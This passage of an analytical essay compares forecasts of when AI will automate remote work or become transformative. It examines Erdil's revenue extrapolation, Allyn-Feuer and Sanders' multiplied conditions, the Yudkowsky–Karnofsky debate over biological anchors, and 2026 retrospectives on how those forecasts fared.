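In April 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-author of GATE, gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance of it within ten years. Erdil had given a much longer median of 40 years in an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, for AI being able to do 99% of remote jobs. Cotra's median in that discussion was 13 years, and Kokotajlo's was four.

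Erdil extrapolates revenue because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. US remote workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year, and Erdil puts the worldwide total at about $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. If it kept growing by the same dollar amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% with every doubling. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s and grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom.

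The same method now gives an earlier date. Li and Bye report that leading AI developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year and would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 at that pace, which implies about $200 billion now. Reaching $20 trillion would take 6.6 doublings, or less than three years at a constant fivefold rate. With Erdil's 30% slowdown it would take about ten years, which puts the date around 2036 instead of 2045. Developers' revenue isn't the same as Nvidia's, and one unusually good year could distort the result, but the calculation shows how much the 20-year figure depended on growth rates in early 2025.

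The $20 trillion threshold is also questionable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If competition keeps AI cheap, it could do all remote work while generating far less revenue than the people it replaced were paid.

Erdil's other main argument is that AI won't speed up its own development much until it has automated a large part of the economy. An AI researcher's job is about as messy as other remote jobs, and researchers need both ideas and compute for experiments. Erdil gave only a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster within a decade without a large increase in chips. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic counts against the first part of this argument, since AI has automated little of the wider economy, but it doesn't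 show whether a tenfold acceleration is possible without many more chips.

### Can the chance by 2043 be below 1%?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach a much lower probability for a more demanding target, which is that by 2043 AI is doing nearly all valuable work at scale, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They list ten conditions and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

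| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
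| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
| Depressions don't stop it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but such probabilities are hard to estimate by intuition. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and requires five steps, each with a 90% chance of success if AGI is easy and 20% if it is hard. Each step alone has a 55% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 5%. But the chance of completing all five is about 30%, because each success makes it more likely that AGI is easy. The correct figures to multiply are 55%, 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%.

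Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They raised their estimates for chip production and chip efficiency, and for the risk of war and regulation, to allow for a world already close to AGI. Still, their five technical estimates don't rise along the list as they do in the example. If the steps share a common cause, such as how good AI is at research, the later estimates are probably too low.

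The third condition depends heavily on their estimate of how much computation the brain performs. They think today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain, and that it will improve by at most two. An AI could then use at most about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They put 80% on AI needing between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more computation than the brain. Spreading that 80% evenly across those eight orders of magnitude gives about a 20% chance of success, close to their 16%. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, as Cotra and Erdil assume, today's hardware is already about as cost-efficient as the brain, and the same method gives about 70%.

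The next table shows how such changes affect the final figure. The 90% and 80% are only illustrations of what someone more impressed by recent progress might assume.

| Assumptions | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.4% |
| Cost condition raised to 70% | 1.7% |
| First three conditions each at 90% | 7.6% |
| The same, with chip and power production at 80% | 13% |
| The same, counting only work that needs no robots | 22% |

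Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also considered whether they had missed other routes and concluded that their conditions were general enough to cover them. The second condition seems avoidable, though. Even if an AI learns a job more slowly than a person does, it can still replace millions of people, because developers need to train it only once. Waymo's software took far longer to learn to drive than a teenager does, but every car in the fleet can now use it.

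The last five conditions, which cover risks such as wars, pandemics and regulation, multiply to 38%. Most compute-based models leave these risks out, so the comparable figure is the one for the technical conditions alone, about 1.1%. That is still very low, mainly because of the first three conditions. The list shows how much has to go right before AI does nearly all work, but the 0.4% isn't robust enough to use as a forecast.

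### How long would firms take to change?

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

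The economic data so far fit this view. In *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, Linford (2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Their inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was also flat. Meanwhile, near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Stewart.

Hong and colleagues suggest instead that margins are flat because a firm saves little when AI does 65% of what a task requires and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. If so, the economic effect should arrive quickly once models meet the full standard. Epoch AI's switch to automated charts supports this, but a small research group can change a routine much faster than a hospital or a bank can. Both explanations are probably right, for different kinds of work, and flat margins are consistent with either.

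Even a modest delay makes short timelines much less likely. In the example from the previous section where compute growth doesn't slow, AI has a 31% chance of being able to do the work by the end of 2030. The table shows the chance that it has also replaced the workers by then.

| Time between ability and replacement | Chance of replacement by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| 1 year | 22% |
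| 2 years | 14% |
| 3 years | 6% |
| 4 years or more | 0% |

A forecaster who expects firms to need three years should give a low probability to mass replacement by 2030, even if they expect compute and algorithms to improve fairly quickly.

### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

AI could shorten many of these delays by helping to design robots and chips, write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and generate practice tasks for later models. Limited deployment also helps. Skorburg describes how Waymo's cars, once reliable enough to carry passengers in a few areas, collected the data the company needed to expand. New firms can build their work around AI from the start, and competition from them may force older firms to change.

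Some delays are harder to shorten this way. A trial that has to follow patients for five years can't finish sooner unless regulators accept another kind of evidence. Kapoor and colleagues treat such limits as problems to work on, and ask, for example, whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing. Erdil also expects automation to eventually speed up further automation, through investment in chips, data and factories across the whole economy, but only after AI has automated much of the economy.

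Automating remote work would be an enormous change even if robots took decades longer. Suppose AI could do the 46% of US work, measured by wages, that people can do from home, and the people who did it moved to other jobs. By Davidson's formula, with ρ at −0.5, total labour input would rise between 1.9-fold and 6.4-fold. With GATE's weight on labour and no new machinery, output would rise between 1.5-fold and 3.3-fold. If that rise took ten years, it would add roughly 4 to 13 percentage points to annual growth. Tens of millions of people would have to find work that can't be done from home, and even the lower figure assumes that they succeed.

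## Were the low probabilities reasonable?

If robots, data or slow-moving firms hold AI back, even an 8% chance of arrival by 2030 could be too high. But most critics of the biological anchors report argued that the figure was too low, or that nobody should have tried to calculate it from biology.

### Yudkowsky's attack on biological anchors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, Yudkowsky argues that when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters can graph only the first, and can't predict the date without knowing the other two. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and he expected human-level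 AI to come with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

Yudkowsky thought the amount of computation a brain does was as poor a guide to when AGI will arrive as the amount of power it uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to be useful, and he expected that they also use computation too differently.

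Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would wait for brute force, even if it could work. Researchers look for cheaper and faster methods, and three decades is long enough for a busy field to find one. He therefore expected AGI before 2050. Existing methods might produce it much sooner than Cotra's model predicted, and if they would take until around 2050, a new method would probably produce it first. This is a reasonable argument against Cotra's median, but a weaker one against a low probability of AGI by 2030. Yudkowsky was unsure when the next method would come and tentatively suggested some time before 2040.

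Cotra's model allows for better methods by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to past systems. It implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2 using methods from before 2017 with about twice the compute, and reached professional-level Go using 2006 methods with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found the Go result absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. His objection has held up well, since algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed.

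His appeal to Platt's law, the half-joking rule that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away, was weaker. Cotra's 2020 median fit the rule, but a reader who fitted a trend line to past forecasts found that it predicted a gap of more than 30 years for her report. The line fit better without forecasts for dates after 2100, and the median gap was then 25 years.

Yudkowsky also denied that the calculation gave even a soft upper bound on the compute required. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps around the level of a future GPT-4. This doubt doesn't support his claim that Cotra's dates were too late, because if brute-force scaling might fail, AGI could also take longer than she expected. He conceded this in the dialogue, writing that you can learn little about dates from biological estimates and that he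 had other reasons for expecting AGI sooner.

His guess about GPT-style models was partly right. OpenAI's pretraining stalled after GPT-4, but only until 2026, and reinforcement learning kept the models improving in the meantime.

### Karnofsky's defence

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky objected that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking an assumption Cotra hadn't made. Cotra had considered that transformative AI might come from an entirely different method. She reasoned that by the time a developer could afford the brute-force route, somebody might well have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. This suggests that the model's probabilities are too low, but Cotra still treated them as a rough central estimate because other considerations suggested they were too high.

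Karnofsky also pointed out that the model estimates only whether some project could afford the compute, not whether anyone would have the data or finish testing the AI system.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon a new method would replace deep learning. Karnofsky thought this was a distinct possibility but saw no reason to be confident it would happen by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs. He has been right so far, as no new method has replaced it.

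Karnofsky had already written, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report and thought developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI in the way its model assumes. He valued the report for showing which probabilities would be hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
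|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run that seemed necessary. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. On most topics he would put the probability at 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

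This defends the report well, but it doesn't justify the 8%. If brute force gives an upper bound on the date, the 8% is only a lower bound, because methods that need less compute can only raise the chance of early arrival. Even that bound isn't firm for 2030, since a developer might have the compute but not the data. Karnofsky accepted that the report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. His case against short timelines was mainly that he had seen no strong argument for them.

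A reader replied that the burden of proof is different when people are deciding how to prepare, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. Karnofsky agreed. His median forecast was about 40 years away, but he often acted as though only 10 to 15 years remained.

### Why three forecasters disagreed by decades

In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave median forecasts of about 2027, 2036 and 2063 for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs. All three took compute-based models seriously, and Kokotajlo considered Davidson's extension of Cotra's model the best one available.

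Kokotajlo's compute requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He thought developers could train a model mostly on very short tasks and add a little practice on long ones. For example, they might combine 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment with up to 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds (about 12 days).

By then, Cotra also expected transformative AI to come from language models and a lot of engineering. But she thought it would take more compute and work than Kokotajlo did, because models were poor at learning unfamiliar skills from a few examples and unreliable on unusual inputs. Useful products had also appeared about two years later than she expected.

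Much of the difference in their dates came from disagreement about whether AI would reach the milestone while developers could still scale up quickly by spending more on available chips. Cotra gave this a 25% chance, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Moving from 25% to 50% takes little evidence. Cotra said a similar gap between them took "literally one bit of evidence", an amount that is easy to find and hard to argue about.

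They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo thought the other two were multiplying the remaining time, while he would add about three years. He argued that people underestimate how long a series of planned steps will take, but that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to correct for that. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027.

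Erdil's median was late mainly because Erdil doubted the models. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, in 30 years, Davidson's model would turn out to have captured all or most of the important considerations. Erdil would roughly agree with Cotra if it had, but saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait if it hadn't. Overall, Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years.

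Kokotajlo then described a scenario in which AI progressed in stages to superintelligence in 2026, and each of them estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events reached a given stage.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 2: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 4: millions use AI as a coworker, and AI researchers report doubled productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
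| 5: AI does basically all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's estimate jumps at stage 5 because an AI that could run a laboratory by itself would already be AGI. The estimate would be lower if the AI did only the technical research. In a later comment, Kokotajlo judged that AI had roughly reached stage 4, a few months later than in the scenario. If so, the participants' 2023 answers imply that even Erdil should give AGI by 2027 a substantial chance. But the participants had found the stages ambiguous, so their answers are better evidence of what would change their minds than of what they now believe.

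### Model output and overall belief

Erdil would have accepted a forecast close to Cotra's if the model was right, but gave an overall median 27 years later. A forecaster's overall belief can differ from a model's output because it also accounts for the chance that the model's assumptions are wrong and for any evidence the model leaves out.

Epoch AI's 2023 review separated forecasts calculated from explicit models from forecasts that people made by judgement. These are some of the results:

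| Forecast | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | model | 8% | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | model | 6% | 11% |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | judgement | 12% | 40% |
| Cotra's 2022 revision | judgement | 15% | 60% |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | judgement | 28% | 60% |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | judgement | 29% | 63% |

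Metaculus's probability for 2030 was more than three times the anchors model's, but its probability for 2050 was only about a third higher. The two forecasts therefore differed mostly in the early years.

The forecasts differed partly because they defined their targets differently. The eight Samotsvety forecasters were predicting an AI that could pass for a highly capable person under expert questioning, while the 314 people on Metaculus were predicting AGI. Either could arrive without causing another industrial revolution. Epoch AI also had to estimate some of the values. For example, it put Karnofsky's probability for 2030 at 24% by fitting a curve to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignoring the one for 2036, which makes the 24% too unreliable to count as his view.

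Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the people making judgements distrusted the models or accepted them but used different inputs. Samotsvety had moved its dates earlier, partly because it now relied less on general historical patterns and more on models of current AI progress. This suggests at least some of its forecasters had come to trust such models more, and expected compute or algorithms to improve quickly.

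### How model error can dominate a small probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a chance *w* that the model is badly wrong and, if it is, a chance *q* that AI arrives by 2030. The overall probability is

(1 − w) × 8% + w × q.

The table shows the result for different values of *w* and *q*.

| Chance the model is wrong | q = 0% | q = 30% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
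| 25% | 6.0% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 19.0% | 29.0% |

If there is a 25% chance that the model is wrong and *q* is 50%, the total is 18.5%. About two thirds of that comes from the case in which the model is wrong. The total therefore depends mostly on two rough guesses about everything the model leaves out, even though the forecaster may have spent months refining the 8%.

Doubting the model doesn't always raise the probability. Erdil expected AGI to take longer if the model was wrong, which corresponds to a low *q*. But an 8% probability can't fall by many percentage points. Even a forecaster who gives the model only a 50% chance of being right, and thinks early arrival impossible otherwise, ends up at 4%. A forecaster who thinks early arrival is more likely if the model is wrong can end up at more than triple the original 8%.

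Doubting the model is also not enough to justify a high probability. To get from 8% to Metaculus's 29%, a forecaster would need to believe, for example, that the model has a 50% chance of being wrong and that, if it is wrong, AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The forecaster should have a reason for expecting AI that soon.

### How have the forecasts done so far?

In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concluded that the structure of Cotra's model had held up remarkably well but an error in its estimate of algorithmic progress had made its conclusion wrong. The model gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as what Alexander considered the current median forecast in 2026. He also credited Yudkowsky's either-or argument for expecting AGI before 2050, although rapid progress in deep learning, rather than a new method, had made the earlier dates plausible.

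Alexander's main lesson was that an unreliable forecast can be too late as well as too early. People who noticed flaws in Cotra's model often concluded that they could keep assuming nothing unusual would happen. He called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

One published rejoinder argued that Alexander had been too generous. It accepted that rough calculations can work when the individual guesses are sound. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, some errors cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the answer, and averaging several such calculations doesn't help. The rejoinder took the anchor dominated by nematodes as a sign that the process behind all the estimates was unsound. It compared Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance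 of help from aliens, which would make a prime minister doubt the rest of the forecast even if the two cancel out.

The rejoinder also argued that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let developers improve AI without making the training run much larger. A reader replied that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how much this approach can improve AI.

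Averaging can't fix bad estimates, as the rejoinder says, but removing the extreme anchors hardly changes Cotra's median, and the most important error didn't involve nematodes. The rejoinder also judges Yudkowsky's forecast to be much better than Cotra's, which is hard to check because he offered few numbers. Alexander's 2022 post, *Biological Anchors*, mentions only even odds on 2030 in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Yudkowsky didn't mean entirely seriously.

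Yudkowsky later made a broader accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), arguing that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement had reached bad timelines by invalid reasoning and let those timelines control funding. One reader objected to treating a median as a firm prediction. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about 30 more years, but nobody would have told her she would die in 2020.

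Shorter-term forecasts are easier to score. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

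| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
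| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Even the *AI 2027* scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In the 2023 discussion, Erdil expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year after a decade, but Anthropic passed that in less than three years.

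Cotra has also continued to underestimate AI's coding ability. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* said the software engineering forecasts she had made that January were already "much too conservative".

These errors are less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed progress between the old and new trends. When the faster trend continued, forecasts on several questions were too low at once.

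Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. In later comments on the 2023 discussion, Cotra wrote that AI was improving at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, but that she still had no AI assistant good enough to book her flights. The test scores are evidence that her dates for AI's abilities were too late. They are weaker evidence about when the economy would change, which matters because she defined transformative AI by its effect on the world.

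### Can an 8% forecast be wrong before 2030?

Some of the inputs behind the 8% were clearly wrong, especially the rate of algorithmic progress. In the earlier worked example, correcting the growth rate alone nearly quadrupled the chance of arrival by 2030.

It is harder to decide whether Cotra's stated uncertainty was too narrow. The range for the compute requirement was wide enough, and the lack of a range for the growth rates mattered little. A more serious problem was that Cotra allowed for model error in only one direction. She reserved 10% of the probability for requirements above every anchor and none for a method needing much less compute than any of them. She discussed that possibility in the text, but readers who took only the 8% from the report wouldn't have known about it.

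The absence of transformative AI by 2030 can't refute the 8% forecast, which implies a 92% chance of that outcome. If transformative AI arrives by then, that will count against the model, but events with an 8% probability happen about one time in twelve. A fairer test compares the 8% with other people's predictions. The table shows how strongly each outcome would favour one forecast over the other, if all the forecasts were about the same event.

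| Rival forecast for 2030 | If AI arrives, evidence for the rival | If it doesn't, evidence for the 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's revision, 15% | 1.9 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Metaculus, 29% | 3.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Yudkowsky's half-serious 50% | 6.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

Someone who starts out equally confident in the anchors model and Metaculus would become 78% confident in Metaculus if AI arrives by 2030, and 56% confident in the model if it doesn't. Neither result would settle the argument. The model also estimates only whether a developer could afford the training, so AI might not arrive even if enough compute is available.

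A collection of small probabilities is easier to test than a single one. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, and AI solved one more than a year before that deadline. One surprise could be bad luck. But when forecasters are surprised in the same direction on mathematics, coding and revenue, their forecasts probably share a wrong assumption, even allowing for the overlap between the questions.

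Forecasters can also recalculate the 8% now, without waiting until 2030, by putting the measured growth rates into the model. The old figure may have been a fair summary of what Cotra knew in 2020, but as of December 2026 it is no longer a sensible estimate of the chance of arrival by 2030.
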